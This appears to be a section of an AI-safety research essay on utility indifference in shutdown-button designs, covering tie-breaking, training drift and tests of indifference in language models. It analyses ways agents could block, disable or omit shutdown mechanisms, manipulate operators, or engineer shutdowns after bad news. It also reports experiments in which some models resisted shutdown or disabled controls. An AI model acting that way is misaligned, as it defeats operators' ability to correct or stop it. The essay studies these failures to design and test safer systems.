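The instruction would affect the agent's choice if the noise depended on it. The chain-store equilibrium fails under any shocks that do not depend on the previous outcome, but Bhaskar and colleagues leave open the case where the shocks do depend on it. Similarly, training might lead an agent to value an action slightly more when somebody has asked for it. The agent would then tend to obey, but only because it slightly preferred to, and its reliability would depend on how large that preference was relative to the noise. If each action's shock lies between −0.001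 and 0.001, an extra 0.002 for the requested action is enough to guarantee obedience.

An operator could also give the agent a reason to obey by threatening consequences for disobedience, such as retraining, which the agent might expect to lower its utility. But the operator then has to be willing to carry out the threat. In the chain store example, the threat of entry fails because the competitors who would have to carry it out are themselves indifferent.

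### Exceptions to the result

History can still matter if some of the conditions fail. Bhaskar and colleagues describe a version of the chain-store game in which both sides choose at the same time. If the competitor stayed out and the store chose to fight in the previous period, both do the same again. Otherwise, the competitor enters and the store accommodates. If the store is patient enough, everyone strictly prefers to follow this rule, so small payoff shocks do not change what they do.

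Another of their examples uses less precise signals. Each person can pay 1 to contribute, receives 2 if the next person contributes, and sees only how many of the previous two people contributed. Everyone can follow the rule of contributing only if both did. Someone who sees that only one person contributed can't tell which one, and for some beliefs about who it was, not contributing is strictly better. The rule still holds under small payoff shocks, although contributing would collapse if each person saw exactly what the previous person had done.

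Longer memory also helps. If the state of the game includes a permanent record of whether the store has ever accommodated an entrant, competitors can stay out for as long as the record is clean. *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, Second Version*, by Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, reports that certain mixed strategies that look back only one period are purifiable if players in the game with shocks can use the whole history, but not if those players also look back only one period.

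Players who can see the whole past may still use strategies that look back only a limited number of periods. *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2012), an earlier version of the 2013 paper, shows that if all but one of the players do this, only Markov equilibria are purifiable.

In the chain-store and contribution examples where history still matters, each player strictly prefers to act on it once the others do. An AI agent's logs could serve as a permanent record that an operator could use to decide which agents to trust. But a record of past instructions would give an indifferent agent a strict preference for acting on it only if something the agent valued depended on the record.

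### Noise that persists across moves

Recent work on purification considers extensive games, in which players move in some order and may move more than once. One can apply Harsanyi's theorem to such a game by treating a whole plan as a single choice and adding shocks to each plan's payoff. Dilmé (2025), in *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, instead adds the shocks to the payoffs of the game's final outcomes. The shocks are usually tiny, but every plan has some small chance of being a player's best whatever the others do. Players therefore reach every point in the game with positive probability, and many equilibria that rely on foolish behaviour at points nobody expects to reach are no longer purifiable.

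Dilmé proves that the purifiable equilibria are exactly the limits of equilibria in games where the payoffs are slightly different and each player has a small chance of being irrational and following a fixed random plan. The irrational plans act as trembles, but an unexpected move is now a sign that the player is irrational and may make more unexpected moves later.

Private payoff noise can undermine cooperation even when both players want the same thing. In one of Dilmé's examples, the first player can stop, which gives both players 2, or continue. The second player can then stop, which gives both 1, or continue. If both have continued, the first player can stop, which gives both 0, or continue, which gives both 3. Reasoning backwards from the end, both players should always continue. But there is also a purifiable equilibrium in which the first player stops at once. If the first player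 unexpectedly continues, the second may conclude that the first has unusual payoffs. If the second player thinks the first is more than two-thirds likely to stop at the end, the second does better by stopping and getting 1. The first player anticipates this and stops at once to get 2.

Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, study games with generic payoffs in which players see every earlier move. If each player moves at most once, only the backward-induction equilibrium is purifiable, and it survives every sequence of shrinking shocks. If a player can move more than once, other equilibria may be purifiable, and some sequences of shocks do not lead to the backward-induction equilibrium. If each player's shocks are also independent and identically distributed across outcomes, the backward-induction equilibrium is again the only one that survives.

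Bhaskar and Stinchcombe add that every purifiable equilibrium produces the same outcome as reasoning backwards. This holds for the centipede game they discuss, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop and every Nash equilibrium ends at the first move. It fails in Dilmé's example, a game of the same type, where reasoning backwards gives each player a payoff of 3 and the other purifiable equilibrium gives each player 2.

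These results differ from the chain-store result partly because of when the shocks occur. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris give players a new shock at each move, so a player's past behaviour doesn't help predict their next shock. If the shocks are instead to final outcomes, a player who moves twice has the same unusual payoffs both times, and the first move can reveal them.

A trained agent whose weights no longer change is probably closer to the second case, because its learned errors persist. The conclusion about obedience still holds, since an instruction that doesn't affect a persistent error can't change the action that the error favours. But the agent's record becomes a better guide to what it will do next. Suppose an agent with free tampering has left its button alone in ten identical situations. If its errors were new each time, the chance of this would be about 1 in 59,000, and the chance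 of it leaving the button alone next time would be one in three. If its errors are fixed, it will keep leaving the button alone as long as the situation stays the same. Retraining would produce new errors, so the operator could not use the record to predict how the next version of the agent will behave.

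## Finding what decides the choice when options are tied

When several options have exactly the same expected utility, the theory allows an agent to take any of them. The agent's behaviour then depends on a tie-breaking rule, which is any process that selects among them, whether a designer wrote it or it came about by accident. In the running example, leaving the button alone, blocking it and pressing it are all worth 10. A designer who wants the agent to leave the button alone needs to know what breaks the tie and whether the result will stay the same.

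### Side effects of touching the button

Armstrong expected the tie to break safely, with the AI leaving the explosives around it alone because that would be "easier", meaning a simpler plan with less chance of failure. Strictly speaking, that makes the simpler plan slightly better, so the options aren't tied. The AI values an explosion as much as a successful defection, but presumably values a botched defection less. If success is worth 10, failure is worth 0 and dealing with the explosives adds a 1% chance of failure, the longer plan is worth 9.9 instead of 10, so the AI skips the extra step.

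The same reasoning works against the designer if interference has a side benefit, as in the arrangement Carey calls brittle. When avoiding the shutdown button carries a trivial penalty, the system doesn't avoid it, and the operator can expect to gain 0.9. When avoiding the button earns a trivial reward, the system avoids it. The operator then faces a 5% chance of losing 50, an average loss of 2.5, and cannot expect a net gain because no outcome in the game is worth more than 2.

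Carey considers a small benefit just as realistic as a small cost, since the system might find another use for the button's hardware or computing power. Suppose that, in the running example, removing the button's monitoring software frees some memory and makes the task worth 0.01 more, so that blocking the button is worth 10.01. The agent prefers whichever action has the higher expected U_N, so by Theorem 4 it will definitely block the button, and the compensation term does nothing to prevent this. Once the design removes the probability of a press from the agent's decision, any other difference between the actions can determine which one it chooses.

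This also affects what the agent builds. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. It could program the machines to halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button. By Theorem 6, the agent will omit this feature if doing so raises expected U_N even slightly, however low U_S is when the machines keep running after a press.

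In the table, the stop function costs the agent 0.01 in U_N, and U_S rates a shutdown with runaway machines at −100.

| | Value of the task without a press | U_S after a press | Compensation term | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines with a stop function | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Machines without one | 10.01 | −100 | 110.01 | 10.01 |

The agent loses 102 in U_S by omitting the stop function, but the compensation term rises by 102.01, so the agent expects to be slightly better off even if someone shuts it down. Soares and colleagues regard this as hard to fix because this compensation is central to the method. A designer also can't simply tell the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else, since it might then waste enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

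### Rules that a designer might add

A designer could instead tell the agent what to do in a tie. Carey notes that without such a rule, the action an exactly indifferent agent selects is often undefined, and considers having the agent defer to the human whenever it is indifferent. But if the design works perfectly, the agent is always indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative. It would therefore defer whenever it could shut down or its actions could change the probability of shutdown. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day while able to press its shutdown button would refer all 1,000 to its operator, so it would save the operator little or no work.

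This objection is weaker against a narrower rule, such as "if several actions are tied, take the one that leaves the button alone", because the agent could then do its job without asking anyone. But the rule only applies to exact ties, and either the extra 0.01 from removing the monitoring software or the private noise discussed earlier would break the tie.

Ties also weaken what anyone can prove about an indifferent agent. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

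- It is obedient, meaning that it would shut down if the human asked, even in circumstances where the human would not normally ask.
- It ensures vigilance, meaning that the human asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse.
- It is cautious, meaning that shutting it down does no harm on average.

They prove that such an agent is beneficial to the human. Utility indifference achieves only a weak form of obedience, in which the agent obeys the requests that actually occur under its policy. An agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to plan a good response to a request it gives zero probability, because that response adds nothing to its expected utility. Obeying and ignoring such a request are therefore tied. If the operator never asks for a shutdown while work is going well, the design doesn't determine how the agent would respond to a new operator who asks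 for one then.

Even the weak guarantee needs strong assumptions. Every first decision that maximises the agent's normal reward must keep the human vigilant and leave the agent able to obey later. One safe option isn't enough, because the algorithm may return any of the tied options. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, the agent's normal reward is slightly higher if it manipulates its operator. The indifferent agent therefore manipulates the operator and then obeys, but the operator may now fail to ask for a shutdown when they need one. The human's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the agent had shut down.

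Carey and Everitt compare this with causal indifference, a variant that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent imagines one world where someone has forced the shutdown request to occur and another where someone has prevented it, and adds up its rewards from both. It doesn't count its own influence on which world it ends up in. In the construction example, with the two worlds weighted equally, including a stop function is worth 10 + 2 = 12 and omitting it is worth 10.01 − 100 = −89.99, so the agent includes it. Because the agent always considers a request, Carey and Everitt can prove full obedience by assuming only that some obedient policy exists. But they still have to assume that the agent's best policies keep the human vigilant, and a causally indifferent agent also manipulates the operator in their example.

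### Accidents of order and sampling

If nobody writes a tie-breaking rule, the software supplies one. Many programming libraries return the first of several equal maximum values, so an agent that lists its actions as "leave, block, press" would leave the button alone. If a programmer sorted the list alphabetically, the same agent would block the button, even though its utilities hadn't changed.

Language models usually choose at random. The model gives each possible next token a score, and the software divides the scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. For two options,

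odds of the first option = exp( score gap / temperature )

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance at any temperature above zero. If the scores differ slightly, the effect depends on the temperature. With a gap of 0.04, the model chooses the higher-scoring option 51% of the time at a temperature of 1, 60% at 0.1 and 98% at 0.01. An agent could therefore look indifferent in tests and then nearly always block its button after someone lowered the temperature to make it more reliable. A language model's scores aren't utilities, but the same formula describes any agent whose probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with that option's utility.

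### What training does to a tie

Training can also break a tie, even if it rewards both options equally. Policy-gradient methods, a common way of training agents by trial and error, sample an action and then adjust its probability according to the reward. Suppose an agent can only leave its button alone or block it, and both always earn a reward of 1. Let p be the probability that it leaves the button alone, and measure its tendency to do so by the log-odds, log( p / (1 − p) ), which are zero when the two actions are equally likely. In the simplest version of the method, with step size η, each update changes the log-odds by

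η × (reward − baseline) × (1 − p) if the agent leaves the button alone

−η × (reward − baseline) × p if it blocks the button

The baseline is a number that the designer subtracts from the reward, usually an estimate of the average reward. With no baseline, each action becomes more likely whenever the agent samples it. These changes average out to zero, but the policy still wanders. If η is 0.1 and the agent starts at 50%, the first update moves it to about 51% or 49%. After 100 updates, the log-odds have typically moved by about 0.5, so the agent leaves the button alone roughly 62% or 38% of the time. Another training run with different random samples could end up on the other side of 50%.

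This wandering is an example of drift, in which behaviour gradually changes in ways that don't affect the agent's payoffs. A policy can also linger near an extreme, where the agent almost always takes the same action, because most updates there are tiny. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) tests different baselines in a problem with three actions and fixed rewards. When the baseline was too low, the policy quickly committed to one action, sometimes a worse one. A higher baseline made the agent more likely to move away from an action it had just taken. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) suggests that reducing this premature commitment may be a more important benefit of baselines than reducing the variance of the updates.

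If the baseline is exactly 1, every update in the example is zero and the policy doesn't change. This preserves the tie, but the behaviour may still be bad, since a model that blocked its button 80% of the time before training will still do so afterwards. If the rewards are equal only on average, individual updates are no longer zero and the policy starts to change randomly again.

The policy can also move without any random noise if the agent has a worse option as well. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes, i and j, changes over time when training follows the exact gradient:

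rate of change of log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

Here a is an outcome's advantage, its reward minus the average reward. If the two tied outcomes are the only ones, both advantages are zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. If there is also a worse outcome, the tied outcomes have the same positive advantage, so the more likely one becomes even more likely relative to the other.

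Suppose an agent starts by leaving its button alone 40% of the time, blocking it 30% of the time and taking a useless action 30% of the time. The first two actions earn 1 and the useless one earns 0. The equation implies that when training has reduced the useless action to 1%, the agent leaves the button alone about 71% of the time and blocks it about 28% of the time. When the useless action is down to 0.1%, the split is about 85% to 15%. If the starting rates for leaving the button alone and blocking it had been swapped, blocking would have gained the same lead. A small initial difference that nobody chose can therefore determine how the agent treats the button after training on the task.

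An entropy bonus, like the one Xu studied, counteracts this. If the agent has only two actions and they earn the same reward, the bonus brings it back to a 50/50 choice after any disturbance, but the agent then blocks the button half the time.

Developers of language models often use a KL penalty instead, which penalises the model for moving its probabilities away from those of the model it started as. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty. For two actions, it implies

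trained odds = starting odds × exp( reward gap / β )

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the rewards are equal, the trained odds equal the starting odds. The tie-breaking rule is then whatever the model had absorbed from its earlier training, including any text about machines that resist being switched off. A weak penalty also magnifies small errors. If training mistakenly gives blocking an extra reward of 0.01, the odds of blocking rise by about 11% when β is 0.1, but about 22,000-fold when β is 0.001.

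*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that training with this kind of penalty has a single best policy, which gives every action some probability as long as the starting model did. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) similarly finds that a KL penalty of any strength creates one stable balance between good and bad behaviour, where training would otherwise drive the model to one extreme. But a very weak penalty can leave that balance very close to the bad extreme.

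Training often fails to preserve a tie. Sinha and colleagues trained agents on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. With two standard methods, the agents settled on a single region, even with an entropy bonus. They kept all four under a version that divided each reward by the estimated probability of its outcome, so that common outcomes no longer received more reinforcement. In an experiment in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every valid output was equally good, but training reduced the variety of outputs almost to nothing for all eight randomly chosen starting models. Neither experiment involved a shutdown button, but they suggest that a trained agent is more likely to settle on one of its tied options than to keep choosing among them at random.

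### Drift in populations that learn

The economists Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) studied a similar problem in *Learning To Be Imperfect*. In their game, a proposer makes a responder a high or a low offer. A high offer gives both players 2. If the responder accepts a low offer, the proposer gets 3 and the responder gets 1, but if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Large populations of proposers and responders play the game repeatedly, and strategies that do better than average become more common.

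Responders do better by accepting a low offer than by refusing it. But if every proposer makes high offers, a responder's willingness to accept low ones never affects its payoff, so the share of responders who would accept them can drift. High offers remain the proposers' best choice while this share is below two thirds, but if it rises above that, proposers switch to low offers.

Gale and colleagues add noise by assuming that a few players in each population mistakenly learn strategies suited to other games. Noise among proposers produces some low offers, and responders learn to accept them. Noise among responders pushes the share who would accept a low offer towards one half, which helps sustain high offers. When both kinds of noise are very small, the outcome depends on their ratio, so making both populations a thousand times less noisy would not change it. If responders are more than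 about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, the population can settle in a state where nearly everyone makes high offers and between 50% and 59% of responders would accept a low one. Otherwise, proposers end up making low offers.

They also suggest that responders might be noisier because people are more careless when little is at stake, and a responder who rarely sees a low offer has almost nothing at stake. An AI agent's response to a shutdown request could drift for a similar reason. If shutdown requests almost never occur in training, training on them has little effect on how the agent responds, but updates made for other purposes can still change its response.

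A simulation can appear to have settled while it is still changing. In one run of a larger version of the game, with 40 units to divide, the most common offer was 9 when the proportion of proposers making each offer first stopped changing to five decimal places. When Gale and colleagues ran the simulation for longer, the most common offer fell to 1. Similarly, an agent whose behaviour towards its button stays steady throughout a test may still be drifting too slowly for the test to detect.

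Binmore and Samuelson (1999), in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, extend this to learning processes in general. They explain that equilibria that differ only in what players would do in situations that never arise often form a connected set, along which behaviour can drift. Whether such a set is stable can depend critically on small perturbations, so they argue that a model has to include them. A designer therefore has to describe these perturbations, as well as the agent's indifference, to predict what the agent will do.

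### Drift over many small steps

Drift can also happen while an agent is running. Suppose an agent makes many small changes to the equipment around its shutdown button, such as moving a sensor or editing a settings file. The equipment starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each change moves it one step up or down. At 0 the button triggers and the agent shuts down, and at 100 the button stops working for good. The compensation term makes every position worth 10, so the agent has no reason to prefer either direction.

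If each step is equally likely to go either way, the agent disables the button half the time and triggers it half the time, after 2,500 steps on average. Now suppose the agent chooses its steps by the temperature formula and values steps towards 100 slightly more. The chance that it disables the button is

1 / ( 1 + exp( −50 × utility gap / temperature ) )

| Utility gap, as a share of the temperature | Chance that a step goes towards disabling the button | Chance that the agent disables the button |
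|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 50.5% | 73% |
| 4% | 51% | 88% |
| 8% | 52% | 98% |

The 50 in the formula is the number of steps from the starting point to either end. A tiny gap affects the outcome of the whole walk as much as a gap 50 times as large affects a single choice. The gap would also be hard to detect before the walk ends, because distinguishing a 51% tendency from a 50% one with reasonable confidence takes about 10,000 observations and the walk lasts only about 1,900 steps on average.

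If the operators return the equipment to 50 and restart the agent after each shutdown, the agent will still eventually disable the button, after an average of one shutdown if the steps are fair. Regular checks that return the equipment to 50 every 500 steps help more. An agent with fair steps then has only about a 2.5% chance of disabling the button between checks, though this risk adds up over a long deployment. A constant bias in the other direction would usually make the agent trigger its own shutdown. Keeping the equipment near 50 requires something that pushes it back from both ends.

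The example assumes that the steps are independent and that each changes the equipment by the same amount. A real agent might undo its own changes or find a way to disable the button in a single step. Still, over any long sequence of tied choices, a design can make every step harmless by the agent's own measure and leave the button disabled at the end.

### An incentive that looks like drift

An agent that sometimes triggers its own shutdown may have a strong reason to do so, created by the compensation term, rather than be drifting. Soares and colleagues describe a case in which a coin toss gives the agent a U_N of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin comes up tails.

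Watching is worth 5. With the compensation term, an action is worth the U_N the agent expects if no press occurs. If the agent builds the arm, the coin must come up heads for no press to occur, so E(U_N | no press) is 10. The compensation term also raises the value of shutdown after tails to 10. The agent therefore prefers building the arm to watching by 5.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 4. The agent still won't give up any U_N just to change the probability of a press, but it gains by linking the press to bad news. The gain can be far larger when the odds are worse. If the agent has only a one in a thousand chance of getting 10 and otherwise gets nothing, watching is worth 0.01, but arranging to be shut down in every other case is worth 10. Soares and colleagues worry that an agent that can't reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it gets bad news,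 so that people shut it down. The agent would also have a reason to remove any mechanism that presses the button after good news, or to change the minds of people who would shut it down then.

An observer can distinguish this behavior from drift by comparing the shutdowns with the coin flips, because the arm presses the button only after tails, and drift should be unrelated to the coin. An observer who recorded only how often the agent shut itself down might confuse the two, since the arm presses the button half the time. Another test is to make building the arm reduce U_N by 0.1. An agent that was merely indifferent to the arm would then stop building it, but the agent in this example would build it for any reduction below 5.

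Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem. The agent would then calculate what it would have received if the same coin had landed the same way and nobody had pressed the button. After tails, that amount is 0, so shutdown would be worth 0 after compensation and building the arm would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Watching is also worth exactly 5, so the agent would no longer prefer to build the arm, but would be indifferent between the two.

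## Measuring indifference in a trained agent

A designer who writes an agent's utility function can calculate whether two options tie, but one who trains the agent usually has to infer this from its choices. A single choice reveals very little, because an indifferent agent may take either option. The designer can learn more by changing the options slightly and seeing how the agent's choices change.

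### A test in four steps

Suppose the agent in the running example is choosing between leaving its button alone and blocking it, both worth 10 by design. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Offer the two options many times and record how often the agent takes each.
2. Swap the order of the options, then their labels and wording.
3. Add a small bonus to one option, then to the other instead.
4. Charge the agent for changing the probability of a press, in some trials for lowering it and in others for raising it.

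| | Equal options, in both orders | Small bonus on each side in turn | Price for changing the probability of a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Any split | Takes whichever option has the bonus | Never pays |
| Weak preference | Favours the same option in both orders | Gives up its favourite only for a bonus larger than the preference | Pays a little, in one direction only |
| Preferential gap | Any split | Ignores the bonus on either side | Usually does not pay |
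| Response bias | Keeps to one position or label, so the option changes with the order | Keeps to it unless the bonus is large | Depends on how the tester presents the choice |

An agent that ignores both bonuses may not have noticed them. To check, the tester can offer the same option with and without the bonus. An agent with a preferential gap will still choose the version with the bonus. A gap between two outcomes doesn't determine how the agent ranks gambles over them, so step 4 is necessary even if step 3 points to a gap.

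Real choices are noisy. Suppose the agent follows the temperature formula with a temperature of 0.1, and the bonus is 0.1. If the agent is indifferent, it blocks the button 73% of the time when the bonus is for blocking and 27% of the time when the bonus is for leaving the button alone. If it prefers blocking by 0.05, it blocks the button 82% and 38% of the time. If its preference were larger than the bonus, the two figures would be about the same.

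A compensation term can make an indifferent agent look as if it has a preferential gap. If the tester adds 0.1 to the agent's utility from shutdown, U_S rises from 2 to 2.1, the compensation falls from 8 to 7.9, and the total stays at 10. If the tester adds 0.1 to the value of the task, both outcomes rise by 0.1. The tester therefore has to attach the bonus to an action, such as blocking, rather than to what follows a press.

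No test of this kind can establish that a preference is exactly zero. If the agent always takes the option it values more, a test with a bonus of 0.1 can't distinguish indifference from a preference of 0.05. Noisy choices can reveal a preference that small, as in the example above, but any fixed number of trials will still miss a small enough preference. A designer may not need to know whether the preference is exactly zero, because an upper limit on it is enough if the agent always loses more by tampering than it could gain.

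### How many trials the test needs

To estimate how often an agent takes an option, with 95% confidence, a tester needs

number of trials = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the true rate and m is the margin of error. For a rate near 50%, this gives:

| Margin of error | Independent trials |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 96 |
| 5 percentage points | 384 |
| 2 percentage points | 2,401 |
| 1 percentage point | 9,604 |

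A short test therefore can't rule out a 51/49 bias, which was enough to disable the button in 88% of the random walks described earlier. Even a test with 9,600 trials would miss this bias about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below 51% as above it. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 19,600 trials.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a tester runs 96 trials in each of 100 scenarios, and the agent's choices within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1. The 9,600 trials then give about as much information as 914 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 3 points. Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 shutdown tests, but these came from only 150 tasks and recorded sessions. They allow for this by resampling whole tasks when they calculate confidence intervals.

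Two other methods can find a small bias with fewer trials. If the agent chooses by the temperature formula, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 increases a 51% bias to 60%, which about 200 trials will usually reveal. With open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, a tester can read the scores for the two answers directly, without repeated trials for that prompt. Both methods work best when the model answers immediately. If it reasons first, the temperature also affects the reasoning, and the final scores depend on what the model has just written.

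### How language models answer when options are nearly equal

Many language models choose by position or label when they have no strong preference. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and required the answer "A" or "B". Offered $3,000 or a car, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking "A" is a way to express indifference. In support, they find that a utility model fits the choices of many language models better if it treats such answers as a 50/50 split.

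This coarse version of the bonus test doesn't establish strict indifference. An agent that was exactly indifferent at $3,000 would take the money at $3,001. If GPT-4o kept answering "A" over a range of sums, it would have either a preferential gap or a preference too weak to overcome its habit of choosing "A". Testing smaller changes in the sum, with the options presented in both orders, would help distinguish the two.

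The second explanation fits the results Buchanan and Foster (2026) report in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They showed seven open-weight models each pair of investment portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% where the model's estimated utilities for the two portfolios were equal. Position seems to add a roughly fixed amount to an option's score, which changes the choice only when the model's preference between the options is small.

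Their correction takes the score of answer A minus the score of answer B in each order, subtracts the second difference from the first, and halves the result. If the difference is 1.04 when A means leaving the button alone and 0.96 when A means blocking it, the preference for leaving the button alone is 0.04 and the bias towards A is 1. The correction assumes that the bias is the same in both orders.

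Buchanan and Foster also offered each model two identical portfolios. Llama 3.1 8B split its choices about 58% to 42% on average, but Gemma 4 31B and Claude 4.6 Sonnet almost always picked the same label. Buchanan and Foster point out that this has no economic consequence, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. A tie over a shutdown button is different because the options are equally good only for the agent. If the agent always takes the first option, the operator's safety depends on which option comes first.

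Averaging over both orders of the options can hide a model's habit of picking the same letter. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values, sampling 20 answers in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so its average was exactly 50%, the same as for a model that was indifferent between the options. Won and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often a model gives the same letter in both orders. This figure needs a baseline too, because a model that answered at random would give the same majority letter in both orders on about 34% of dilemmas.

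Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found the same pattern in a game where both actions are equally good against an opponent equally likely to make either move. Three open-weight models, reasoning before they answered, chose the first-listed action in at least 1,432 of 1,440 replies. Three commercial models did so in 348 to 355 of 360. Foster had varied the order of the actions, so each was still chosen about half the time overall.

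Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably stop a model from choosing the same letter when the options are swapped. Won and colleagues found that Opus did this on 61% of dilemmas through a subscription tool that asked for only a letter, and on 22% when it could reason at length. But Buchanan and Foster found that the bias grew in all four smaller models that they asked to explain their reasoning first, and in one of them it also changed direction. A tester should therefore use the agent's deployment settings.

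Letting a model say that it has no preference may not avoid these problems. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B answered 60 questions about which of two bundles someone would prefer, based on a list of preferences that did not settle the matter. They almost never chose "can't decide", even with the lists rewritten in ordinary language. These questions were about other people's preferences, but a model that overlooks gaps in those may also fail to report gaps in its own.

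### Why models seldom choose at random

Some designs train agents to choose randomly, for example between shorter and longer lives, although indifference itself doesn't require an agent to choose each option half the time. Language models are bad at choosing randomly. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for single random numbers from 15 probability distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution.

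Models understand the instruction but have difficulty producing randomness. According to *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), models can judge whether a set of coin flips matches a stated bias but struggle to produce such flips. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that leading models can convert random numbers from one standard distribution to another but can't reliably generate random numbers themselves. In Foster's experiments, no model reliably followed stated probabilities unaided, and access to a random number generator greatly improved the results.

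A lopsided choice rate may therefore reflect poor sampling, and an agent that calls a random number generator can produce a 50% rate whatever it prefers. The bonus and the price are better evidence of what the agent values.

### What current shutdown tests measure

The best-known shutdown tests put a task in conflict with an order to stop. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which 13 models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message told them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three models resisted between 88% and 95% of the time: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt put shutdown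 above all other instructions.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 episodes for each set of instructions. They used a stricter standard, counting anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply. Gemini complied 7% of the time with the original instructions, 84% with a warning that it must allow shutdown, and 100% once the instructions put shutdown first and explained how to carry it out. It still complied every time when told that a newer model would replace it. o3 and o4-mini also complied fully with the clarified instructions in 500 episodes.

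If a model complies in all 1,000 episodes, its true failure rate for that set of instructions is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This doesn't establish that the model is indifferent to shutdown, because a clear instruction acts like a large bonus for complying and would hide a small preference for staying on. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that their results don't rule out a mild preference, and say that the models' sensitivity to wording makes the test too noisy to measure one.

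Biyani and colleagues tested more settings, using six wordings of the request and ten points in each recorded session. An agent could stop, postpone, refuse or check the request's signature. The results depended a lot on whether the agent trusted the request. On the command-line tasks, removing the signature check raised non-compliance from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B, and from 0% to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Agents can also trust too much. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake shutdown requests that the experimenters hid in the files and data it was reading.

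These experiments mainly measure what an agent does after it learns that a shutdown is coming, whereas utility indifference concerns what it does beforehand to make a shutdown more or less likely. If its compensation were 0.1 too low, an agent built to the design of Soares and colleagues would still comply with every request that reached it, but it would block the button whenever doing so sacrificed little enough utility. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would appear fully compliant.

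### Turning a shutdown test into a test of indifference

A test for indifference has to let the agent influence whether a shutdown request arrives. Biyani and colleagues suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, where the agent can tamper with it. For example, an agent might be working on a coding job with a 50% chance of a scheduled stop and have access to a setting that raises or lowers that chance.

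Even if the experimenter promises 10 points whether or not the stop occurs, the agent may not value the two outcomes equally. It may care about finishing the job, as Gemini's reasoning suggested it did in the maths test. So the experimenter should vary the points for a stopped job and record when the agent gives up points to avoid a stop, when it gives up points to cause one and when it does neither.

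Varying the penalty for using the setting helps to distinguish a tie from a preferential gap. Suppose using the setting loses the agent 0.05 points and changes the probability of a stop by 0.5. An agent that maximises expected points, plus some fixed value for finishing, will leave the setting alone over a range of awards 0.2 points wide. If the penalty falls to 0.01 points, the range shrinks to 0.04. If the agent has a preferential gap, part of the range should remain however small the penalty becomes.

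Matched versions of the same task would show whether the agent changes the setting because doing so is useful. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built such a test in *Instrumental Choices* for shortcuts that generally broke the rules, including disabling shutdown controls. They ran ten models on seven tasks, each in eight versions. The rules allowed the shortcut in two versions, but it helped with the task in only one, so a difference in how often agents took it could be attributed to its usefulness. Agents took the shortcut in 5.1% of the 1,680 runs. Blocking the official way to finish the task raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. With three runs for each combination of model, task and version, the design can detect large effects but not a 51/49 bias.

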